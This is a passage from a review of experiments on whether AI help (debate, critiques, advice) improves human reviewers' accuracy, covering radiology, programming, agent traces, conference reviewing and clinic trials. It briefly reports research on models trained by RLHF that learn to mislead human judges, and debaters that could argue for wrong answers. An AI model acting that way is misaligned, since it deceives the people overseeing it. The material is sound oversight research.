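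Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while consultancy left it at about 50%. The percentages imply that the debate group had 92 people, with 38 correct before the debate and 53 after. Even 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than chance. The debate group's low start also makes its gain look larger, since the consultancy group began at 51%. If that ten-point gap was due to chance, the debate group would probably have improved somewhat anyway.

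Two other groups in the same study also judged a debate individually before they discussed it. They gained 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was significant. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which is better than chance. This 10-point gain is probably a more reliable estimate than the headline figure of 16 points.

So arguments can help people even without verified quotations, though the Parrish experiments might suggest otherwise. However, 59% is far below the 88% that reviewers reached with GPT-4-Turbo and a hidden story. Confidence also predicted accuracy less well. Reviewers who were at least 85% confident after reading a debate were right 75% of the time, whereas Khan's reviewers were right 94% of the time when they were at least 75% confident. Khan and colleagues had warned that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong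 answer was correct. Accuracy may also have been low because Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

Combining several reviewers' verdicts can recover some of the lost accuracy. In the Carro study, confidence-weighted votes were right 65% of the time after debate, up from 46% before. In the Khan study, pooling up to six verdicts the same way raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. But in the Google DeepMind study, voting did not improve accuracy once reviewers had seen the AI's full report and confidence. Perhaps reviewers who hear both sides are less likely to make the same mistakes as each other.

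### When only the reviewer finds it hard

These experiments differ in many ways besides difficulty, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of difficulty. Comparisons within an experiment isolate it better, and two of them suggest that assistance helps reviewers more when they know less.

Parrish and colleagues used two criteria to select the incorrect answer options for the single-turn experiment. Some options had fooled people who read in a hurry, some were the most tempting to people who had read everything, and about half met both criteria.

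| Who found the wrong option tempting | Story only | With quotations | With quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried readers | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Careful readers | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Quotations added 4 points on the questions that unassisted reviewers found easiest and 10 points on the hardest. This pattern is suggestive at best, because unassisted scores on the hardest questions may have been low partly by chance, which would make the gain look too large. In the pilot tests, quotations also helped less when reviewers could search more effectively for themselves, since extra time helped most when reviewers had only the story.

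The study of COVID-19 claims gives a stronger result. Rahman and colleagues divide sessions by how confident the reviewer was at the start. They publish the final accuracy in each group and the rates at which people corrected mistakes or abandoned right answers. These figures are enough to calculate the starting accuracy and the number of sessions.

| Initial confidence | Debate sessions | Accuracy before and after | Consultancy sessions | Accuracy before and after |
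|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (below 40%) | 60 | 57% → 77% | 55 | 49% → 56% |
| Moderate (40–70%) | 159 | 56% → 67% | 158 | 55% → 56% |
| Strong (above 70%) | 229 | 70% → 71% | 235 | 69% → 63% |

In the low-confidence sessions, debate corrected 16 mistakes and caused 4. In the high-confidence sessions, it corrected 23 and caused 21, a net gain of only two. Confident reviewers still had plenty of mistakes to correct, so a shortage of mistakes doesn't explain the small gain. People who are unsure may be more willing to change their minds, but that alone would not make their changes so much more accurate.

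These groups are not random, and each person contributed several sessions. In Carro and colleagues' study, less confident people also gained more, but only by 4 to 5 points, and the difference was not significant.

### When the model finds it hard too

In the hidden-story experiments, the advisers had the text and usually knew which answer it supported. A question is harder for the adviser when the evidence is difficult to find or the answer requires knowledge the adviser lacks. The formula for an unanswered claim suggests that as $f$ falls in such cases, the opponent's failure to object gives the reviewer less information and the gain shrinks towards zero.

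Khan and colleagues came closest to testing this with people. They kept the story hidden but replaced GPT-4-Turbo with weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. Human reviewers became significantly less accurate, even though the weaker models were also less convincing when arguing for wrong answers. The weaker debaters were tested on different questions, which leaves some doubt, but debate with GPT-4 models had scored between 86% and 92% across several other sets of questions.

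In their analysis of the debates that reviewers judged wrongly, the right answer was hard to prove with quotations in 26% of cases and depended on large inferences beyond the text in 14%. An adviser may know such an answer and still be unable to prove it. Tests with verified quotations are therefore fairly favorable to debate, because many scientific and ethical questions have no passage that settles them.

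The gains also disappear in experiments with unreliable models. Google DeepMind's opposing reports on uncertain sentences brought no significant overall gain, and neither did GPT-3.5's two-sided arguments in the Recchia study. The two sides never replied to each other in these experiments, so weak models may not be the only reason the gains disappeared.

Training models on reviewers' verdicts about hard questions also carries the risk that Saunders and colleagues warned of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested models on QuALITY questions and programming problems before and after such training, and reported that human approval rose out of proportion to correctness. A lone adviser trained this way could make reviewers less accurate than they would be without help.

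The gains therefore tend to grow when a question is harder for the reviewer and shrink when it is harder for the adviser. The largest gains, around 30 points, come from questions that the reviewer cannot answer but for which the adviser can prove the answer. They fall to roughly 10 points or less when the adviser can offer only arguments or the evidence is contested, and to around zero when the adviser is also unsure. These figures come from different experiments, with different models and baselines. No experiment with human reviewers seems to have varied both kinds of difficulty at once, for example by separately changing how much of a text the reviewer and the advisers can see.

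## Do experts gain less than novices?

Debate helped most when reviewers knew least about the question, which suggests that novices should gain more from AI help than experts. Novices miss more flaws, so an AI critic can help them find more. But critics also flag flaws that don't exist, and experts may be better at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

Both expectations can hold at once, because the first is about hits and the second is about false alarms. Suppose a novice and an expert judge the same 100 answers, of which 40 are flawed. The novice misses 28 of the flaws. The AI points out 20 of those, and the novice accepts 16. The expert misses 12 flaws. The AI points out 6 of those, and the expert accepts 5. The AI also wrongly flags 12 sound answers that neither person had flagged. The novice accepts 9 of these false alarms and the expert accepts none.

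| Invented example | Novice alone | Novice assisted | Expert alone | Expert assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers caught (of 40) | 12 | 28 | 28 | 33 |
| Sound answers wrongly flagged (of 60) | 6 | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 66% | 73% | 85% | 90% |
| Sensitivity index d′ | 0.76 | 1.20 | 2.17 | 2.58 |

The novice gains far more hits than the expert and slightly more accuracy, but also makes nine more false alarms. Their gains in d′ are almost equal. If only 10 of the 100 answers were flawed and the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, assistance would lower the novice's accuracy from 84% to 74.5% and raise the expert's from 92.5% to about 94%. In this example, the novice gains more accuracy than the expert only when more than about 35% of the answers are flawed.

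### Radiologists reading chest X-rays

Researchers can define expertise by training and experience or by how well someone does unassisted. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tested both definitions on 140 radiologists, who read chest X-rays from 324 patient cases and gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 findings, such as a rib fracture or a collapsed lung. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 that performs about as well as board-certified radiologists. It showed only its probability for each finding.

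Of these radiologists, 107 read 60 cases each, 30 with the AI and 30 without it. The other 33 read the same 60 cases both with and without it, in sessions two weeks apart. The researchers measured how far each probability was from the average judgement of five chest specialists.

The AI barely changed the overall average error, but some radiologists' average error fell by as much as 1.4 points and others' rose by as much as 1.3. These changes are meaningful, since average errors without the AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

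Experience did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI assistance. Yu and colleagues looked at years in practice (six or fewer versus more than six), specialization in chest radiology, and previous use of AI tools, and combined them to predict who would gain more. The group they expected to gain less improved by 0.09 points and the other group by 0.07, with 95% intervals of about 0.3 points on either side.

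The size of the AI's error mattered more. When the AI's probability estimate was within 20 points of the specialists' judgement, the radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points. When it was off by 40 to 60 points, their error rose by 3.6 points, and when it was off by more than 80, their error rose by 16.8. The last figure comes from only 371 readings, and the AI had put the probability too high in all of them. The link with the size of the AI's error was less clear when the researchers measured how well radiologists distinguished patients with a finding from those without it.

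The AI's overestimates generally did more harm than its underestimates. When its prediction was 20 to 40 points too high, the radiologists' error rose by 2.9 points, but when it was too low by the same amount, their error fell by 2.7 points. Perhaps radiologists tend to set probabilities too high when unaided, and a low prediction corrects them. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a mechanism from these figures, because the AI's mistakes may also be concentrated in particular kinds of cases.

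### Why weak reviewers seem to gain more

Yu and colleagues also tested whether radiologists who did badly without the AI gained more from it. Simply comparing each person's unassisted score with their improvement gives a misleading answer because of regression to the mean. A low score partly reflects bad luck, which is unlikely to repeat, so people who score low on a first test tend to do better on a second one without any help.

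Suppose 300 equally skilled reviewers each judge 20 answers, with a 60% chance of being right on each. By luck alone, the lowest-scoring third will average about 48% and the highest-scoring third about 72%. On a new set of answers, both groups will average about 60%. If the reviewers used an AI assistant that had no effect in the second test, it would seem to have raised the lowest-scoring group's accuracy by about 12 points and lowered the highest-scoring group's by the same amount.

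The size of the distortion depends on how much of the variation in scores is luck. If the true gain has nothing to do with skill, a regression of gain on unassisted error will still have a slope of

$$\frac{V_{\text{luck}}}{V_{\text{skill}} + V_{\text{luck}}},$$

where each $V$ is a variance. If luck accounts for 30% of the variance, every additional point of unassisted error will appear to bring 0.3 points of gain.

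When Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' skill and improvement on the same cases, the slope relating the two was 0.31 and highly significant. They then used split sampling, measuring skill on one set of cases and improvement on another, and the relationship was no longer significant. Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more from the AI, and stronger ones still performed better when everyone had it.

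*Beyond AI advice* sorts people into thirds by their accuracy without AI, so a difference in gains between the thirds could be due only to luck. Grouping people by job or training avoids this problem because their test scores don't determine which group they are in.

### More hits and more false alarms for beginners

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment that closely matches the invented example. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, in 20 brain scans. Three were trainees with a year or less of experience reading brain scans, three were qualified radiologists, and three were qualified brain specialists. Commercial software marked possible aneurysms, and half of the scans contained at least one false mark.

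Each reader saw every scan twice, once with the AI's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. In each session, readers had the marks for only half of the scans, so that practice would not favour either condition.

| Experience | Aneurysms found, alone → assisted | False-alarm rate, alone → assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 69% → 100% | 19% → 34% |
| Moderate | 97% → 97% | 30% → 21% |
| Great | 94% → 97% | 12% → 6% |

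The trainees' gain in hits was significant, but none of the changes in false-alarm rates were. The trainees' ratings of the falsely marked places are better evidence that the marks misled them. They were certain that no aneurysm was present in 19 of 30 of these judgements without the AI, but in 7 of 30 when they saw the false mark. The brain specialists were certain in 19 of 30 with and without the AI. The average false-alarm rate across all nine readers was 21% either way, so an analysis that didn't separate readers by experience would have missed the trainees' problem.

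With only three readers at each level, one unusual reader could change the result. Kim and colleagues also chose the scans based on the AI's correct and false marks, so the experiment doesn't show what trainees do when the AI overlooks an aneurysm.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience also reduced the harm from wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, all three experience groups rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct on 20% and even the most experienced on only 46%. The experiment compared wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestions, so part of the drop may have occurred because the mammograms with wrong suggestions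 were harder.

### Physicians with a language model

Experts can also benefit less because they ignore good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which experts discounted even superior recommendations, while novices followed poor ones. In one of those studies, experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

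This may help explain the disappointing result of a well-known trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their normal resources, such as medical reference sites and Google, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. For each case, physicians named three possible diagnoses, gave the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored the whole answer without knowing which group the physician was in.

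Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The estimated difference was 2 points (interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so access to it closed little of the gap between physicians and the model.

Senior physicians gained 0.5 points and residents gained 3. The published interval for the senior physicians, −9 to 1, is probably a misprint because it is not centred on 0.5. The upper limit should be about 10. With that correction, the residents' extra gain of 2.5 points has an interval of roughly −10 to 15, so the trial gives almost no information about which group benefits more.

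Under-reliance may not fully explain the physicians' small gain. Researchers gave GPT-4 the full case with a prompt they had refined, whereas the physicians had no training in using the model and may have received worse answers. The model's score is also based on three runs of six cases.

Medical students gained much more in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*. The half of the 68 students who had a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the other half. In one case, 85% of the assisted students and none of the unassisted ones got the diagnosis right. The cases and scoring differed from those behind the physicians' 2-point gain, so comparing the two results does not isolate the effect of expertise.

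Comparisons within a study are fairer, and several show larger gains for less experienced doctors. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, non-specialists raised their accuracy on stroke treatment from 60% to 85%, and junior specialists from 67% to 83%. Expert specialists had no significant gain, probably because they had little room to improve. A smaller gain for that reason doesn't mean that experts use advice badly.

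Some of these studies have weaker designs. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 doctors at four levels of experience diagnosed five cases, then diagnosed them again with a model's suggestions. With the suggestions, the levels no longer differed significantly, but each level had only seven doctors, and all of them had already diagnosed the cases once. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, the least experienced radiologists also improved most, but the assisted session always came second. Neither design can fully separate the effect of the model's help from the effect of a second look at the cases.

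A non-significant difference between groups is also poor evidence that they benefit equally. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* makes this point about its 42 doctors, whose gains did not differ significantly by seniority (p = 0.10). Pooled results also vary by task. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* reports no significant improvement for junior or senior radiologists. In *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, junior doctors with AI still did worse than senior doctors with AI after adjustment for scan type.

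### What diagnosis can show about finding flaws

These medical experiments are good evidence that wrong advice can mislead experts and that job title poorly predicts who will benefit from advice. The aneurysm study is the most similar to reviewing with critiques, because each mark points to a specific place the reader can inspect.

But a doctor making a diagnosis has to produce an answer from a scan or a patient's history, while a reviewer has to decide whether a finished answer contains an error. That answer often comes with a convincing argument, which could lead the reviewer to miss the error. Knowing the subject may therefore help reviewers in a different way than it helps doctors make diagnoses. The diagnostic studies do not measure how many false steps in fluent reasoning an expert or a novice would catch, or how often either would object to a sound step.

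### Repairing faulty programs

In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked 11 experts and 19 less skilled programmers to repair programs that GPT-4 had written for 30 competition problems. Every program failed some of the tests. Six of the experts were medallists in national or international olympiads. The researchers assigned people to the two groups using a survey and checked their skill in a warm-up test, so luck in the main experiment did not affect who counted as an expert.

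In the assisted condition, GPT-4 split each program into smaller functions and described what each one was for. The new version had to give the same test outputs as the original. GPT-4 gave no verdict or correct solution, so people could not gain by copying its answer. In one example, it put two special cases into separate functions, and people quickly noticed that a third was missing.

| Programs fully repaired | Unassisted | Assisted | Gain | Share of failures removed |
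|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% | 33.3 points | 48% |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% | 33.3 points | 77% |

Experts and novices gained the same number of percentage points, equivalent to ten more of the 30 programs. But experts had fewer failures without assistance, so it eliminated a larger share of theirs. Which group gained more therefore depends on the measure used.

Assisted non-experts did slightly better than unassisted experts. The difference is equivalent to only two programs, which supports Wen and colleagues' claim that the two groups were comparable, but is too small to show that the non-experts were better. Assisted experts did much better than assisted non-experts. The non-experts were far from beginners, since they could solve medium-difficulty problems on a popular practice site.

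The experiment measured repair, not detection. Every program was faulty, so participants could not raise a false alarm by rejecting a sound one. Wen and colleagues also did not test programs chosen for subtle errors that people tend to overlook. When people chose between two versions of a program without repairing them, they picked the more helpful one 49.5% of the time, about chance, which suggests that asking users what they like is a poor way to design such tools.

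In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), programmers with less than five years' experience debugged code much better with a language model than without one, while more experienced programmers did better without it, by a smaller but clear margin. However, the researchers suggest that people who know the particular programming language well can use a model's suggestions more effectively because they have learned to spot hallucinations. The benefit of a model may therefore fall with general experience but rise with knowledge of the material.

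### Judging finished replies

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) came closer to error detection by asking people whether finished replies were good or bad. The replies were tutors' attempts to praise a student who had solved a maths problem. Effective praise mentions the student's effort, for instance, rather than just saying "good job". The judges were 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people from Prolific, and everyone first read guidelines with examples.

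Each person judged 20 replies alone and 20 with each of four displays. One display showed only a verdict from a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and the others added written reasoning, highlighted words or both. The researchers arranged the replies so that the AI was right on 80% of them. The table averages the four displays, and accuracy where the AI was right is calculated from the other published figures.

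| Accuracy, alone → assisted | Trained tutors | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| All replies | 70% → 72% | 71% → 76% |
| AI right | 75% → 82% | 78% → 89% |
| AI wrong | 48% → 30% | 46% → 20% |

Lay people gained more than tutors when the AI was right and lost more when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, lay people would gain more overall whenever the AI was right more than about 64% of the time. Below that, the tutors' reluctance to follow the AI would be an advantage. Neither group matched the AI's accuracy of 80%.

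Chen and colleagues grouped people by training, as Kim and Goh did, so regression to the mean does not explain the difference. But the difference in overall gain was not significant (p = 0.34). More importantly, without help the tutors did no better than lay people despite their training, perhaps because the guidelines had taught the lay people enough. The tutors were also much younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39. The experiment is therefore better evidence that trained people resist advice than that they can tell good advice from bad.

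The judgements were also quick, taking about seven seconds without AI, and people had written the replies. Expertise could matter more when reviewing a long answer from a model. The lay people's larger gain also may not hold for paid online workers in general. In their pooled data on generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers tended to benefit less than other participants. Crowdworkers may differ from other people in effort as well as knowledge.

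Experts who notice an AI's mistake may not act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Experts detected 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four, but they rarely revised their own ratings. The experiment included no novices, but it shows that a measure based only on final ratings can miss some of the errors experts detect.

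Experts also seem to review AI output differently from novices. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals and found that experts more often broke tasks down and reviewed the AI's work critically. Novices more often delegated, copied the output and checked only its surface. The experts' approach had a drawback, because ways of working that preserved people's understanding tended to leave more of the task unfinished.

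An expert can be a novice in parts of a single document. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written criticisms of research papers. One scientist accepted several criticisms with the same remark: "I am not an expert in this analysis procedure, but this critique seems reasonable."

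## Do the gains hold in agents' work and in professional practice?

Most of the experiments so far used short, self-contained items, such as a summary, a small program or a multiple-choice question. An AI agent can leave a long record of searches, clicks and decisions, and one bad assumption among them can make the final answer wrong. Professionals have to catch naturally occurring errors while doing the rest of their job, without an answer key.

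### Checking what an agent did

Magentic-UI, an agent from Microsoft Research, uses a web browser on a person's behalf and shows them a trace, which is a list of its plans, actions and summaries with screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors with this trace and with other displays. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

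In the opening study, participants ran several tasks at once with the usual trace and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them found the correct answer. Participants did better when they asked the agent to put a pizza in an online cart, where one of nine results was wrong.

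The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text linked to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people correctly judged it wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart (9 of 23 verdicts), 52% with the linked text (12 of 23) and 65% with the checklist (15 of 23). These numbers are small, and each display came with different tasks, so the tasks could easily explain the ranking. The participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still carry out one step badly.

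For the final, controlled study, the researchers added the checklist to the full trace. The checklist marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked each one to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, four with the usual trace and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published averages.

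| | Usual trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers rejected (of 24) | 2 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The hit rate was 54% with both interfaces, so the small gain in accuracy comes entirely from two fewer false alarms. The gain is 0.18 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.94. People caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, but the interval for that difference (−1.54 to 0.12) also includes zero.

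The change in confidence is more worrying. With the usual trace, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones. With the new interface, they were about equally sure of both, so a manager could no longer use low confidence ratings to decide which answers to check again. This finding rests on eleven wrongly accepted answers per interface, and the interval for the rise in confidence on those answers (0.01 to 1.88) barely excludes zero.

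The checklist's design may explain both results. The researchers wrote it by hand and based it on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green tick. A critic that checked those claims independently might have raised the hit rate, but the study didn't test one. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the interfaces.

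### Flaws that pass the automatic checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how many flaws people find in an agent's work when no dedicated critic points them out. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent to write short functions for managing a gym. The agent produced correct code, code with a planted flaw that passed the automatic checks, or code that visibly failed them. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own tests and question the agent.

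They fixed 28 of the 71 flaws that had passed the checks, or 39%.

| Task | Planted flaw | Fixed | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class conflicts | Merges classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.1 |
| Attendance | Drops people who attend a second class | 3 of 12 | 4.1 |
| Equipment status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.0 |
| Waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.3 |
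| Class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.8 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.5 |

The success rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, while average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5. With about twelve people per task, each rate is imprecise, but the 95% intervals for the hardest and easiest tasks (0–38% and 43–95%) don't overlap. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the flaw.

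In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond the required tests, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could reveal the flaw. For the billing task, such evidence might be a test with a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Many people instead reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code.

When people produced evidence that revealed a flaw, they recognised the flaw in 30 of the 35 cases. This supports the basic argument for critiques, that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. However, people who think of the right test probably understand the task better, so a smaller share might recognise the flaw if a critic gave everyone the same evidence.

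Participants also improved during the session. Halfway through, they saw the results of their first three tasks, and the share of flaws they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better aimed. The improvement may have come from the feedback, from practice, or from realising that the study contained traps. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, though only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden flaws that came straight after a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct result came in between, and those 11 came from only six people.

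### AI feedback for conference reviewers

The largest randomised study of AI help for reviewers took place at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who built the feedback tool, ran the study with the conference and reported it in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025). They randomly assigned each submitted paper to have none, half or all of its reviews selected for feedback. Of 44,831 reviews, they selected 22,467 and sent feedback on 18,946. The tool rated most of the other selected reviews as already good enough.

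The tool used several copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to read the paper and the review. It commented on vague criticisms, misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks in the review. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on the language model Llama. The tool pointed out that the paper already had results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. If each review is independent, the 95% interval for this 17-point difference is about 16.4 to 17.9 points. But the comparison isn't fully random, because it leaves out reviews that were selected for feedback but received none. Counting all of those as not updated reduces the difference to 13 points, which is a lower limit for the effect of being selected.

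A reviewer can update a review without finding another flaw in the paper, and nobody measured whether reviewers with feedback found more errors. The developers designed the tool to improve the criticisms reviewers had already made and to avoid suggesting new ones. Two AI researchers compared old and new versions of reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the new one in 89 of 100 cases (interval roughly 81% to 94%). The reviewers in these cases had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result is weak evidence about the average review. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with feedback on at least one review and 30.8% for papers with none, which was not a significant difference.

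The tool rarely corrected reviewers' misunderstandings, the part of its job closest to removing false alarms. To avoid hallucinated corrections, its developers required a direct quotation from the paper to prove the reviewer's mistake.

### Warnings during clinic visits

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tested AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o that looks for clinical errors during the patient's visit. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. AI Consult checked the patient's electronic record as the clinician filled it in, but the clinician still made every decision. The tool returned a green tick, a yellow warning that the clinician could ignore, or a red warning that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

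*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool, and the analysis included 57 clinicians with it and 49 without it. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know about the tool or which group a visit belonged to, then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

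OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse it and selected the physicians, and several of its employees are co-authors. The blind rating limits how much this could have influenced the scores, but the study is not an independent test of OpenAI's model.

Korom and colleagues report the relative fall in errors and the number of visits needed to prevent one error, which together give the error rate in each group. For diagnosis, the tool prevented one error in every 18.1 visits, or 5.5 per 100. If 5.5 percentage points is a 16% fall, the error rate without the tool was 5.5/0.16, or about 34.5%.

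| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Difference | Relative fall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 8.8 points | 31.8% (21.9–40.5) |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 3.6 points | 10.3% (1.0–18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 5.5 points | 16.0% (6.9–24.2) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 7.2 points | 12.7% (6.8–18.3) |

The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Agreement between pairs of physicians ranged from 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement would tend to make the tool's effect look smaller than it was. But if the physicians consistently favored fuller notes, the effect could look larger than it was, because the tool also prompted clinicians to record missing information.

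### Comparing clinics with laboratories

Penda reported a 16% relative fall in the diagnostic errors that remained, while OpenAI's summary study reported an absolute rise of 18 points in the hit rate, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Suppose a share $p$ of the work starts out flawed, and assistance raises the hit rate from $H_0$ to $H_1$. If people correct every flaw they find and introduce no new ones, the remaining errors fall from $p(1-H_0)$ to $p(1-H_1)$. The relative fall is

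$$\frac{H_1-H_0}{1-H_0}.$$

A 16% fall could therefore mean a rise in the hit rate from 10% to 24%, or from 80% to 83%. We can't tell which is closer without knowing what share of their own errors Penda's clinicians would have caught unaided.

The laboratory studies report hit rates with and without assistance, so their results can be converted into reductions in missed flaws. Assistance cut the number of missed flaws by 25% in the summary study and by about 45% in the GenAudit experiment, but made no difference in the 2024 code-review experiment with GPT-4. Penda's reductions of 13% in treatment errors and 16% in diagnostic errors are within this wide range.

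Even these converted figures are not fully comparable. Laboratory reviewers can find a flaw without having to fix it, and their false alarms don't count as missed flaws. Penda's figures reflect the errors that remained after clinicians had corrected some and perhaps introduced others by following bad advice. Neither the Penda study nor the ICLR study measured how well the AI performed alone, so their results concern augmentation and cannot show complementarity.

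### Ignored alerts and learning

During testing, Penda found that AI Consult gave too many red warnings about gaps in patients' histories. Penda relaxed the threshold because clinicians who see too many alerts may start to ignore them. Korom and colleagues did not measure this alert fatigue directly. Their nearest measure is the share of visits "left in red", where the AI's last response on some part of the visit was still a red warning. A clinician might leave a visit in red because of fatigue, but also because they never saw the warning or had good reason to disagree with it.

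At first, 35–40% of visits ended this way in both groups, so showing clinicians the warnings had changed little by itself. (For clinicians without access, the tool ran invisibly and recorded the warnings they would have seen.) Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians who ignored warnings and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

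The error rates in the table come from this later period, so they measure the combined effect of the AI and a campaign to make people use it. In the first month, treatment errors had fallen by only 4.3% (interval −3.0 to 11.1). But the intervals for the two periods overlap, and the effect on choosing tests was slightly larger in the first month, so how much the campaign added is uncertain.

Clinicians also seem to have learned from the warnings to avoid problems before the AI flagged them. The share of visits in which the AI's first response on some part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool, but stayed at 45–50% in the other group. This happened for treatment warnings too, so better record-keeping is probably not the whole explanation.

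The warnings did contain information about errors. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the last diagnosis warning was red, compared with 21% where it was green. Still, they accepted more than half of the diagnoses left in red. Clinicians may have overruled these warnings because they were wrong, so the 46% figure probably understates how often red warnings in general were right.

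### Better notes and healthier patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of the same tool that measured patient outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the AI. Experts decided which of the 9,691 enrolled patients had suffered a treatment failure within 14 days.

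Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because some clinics had very different numbers of patients in the two groups. The trial therefore can't establish whether the AI reduced failures.

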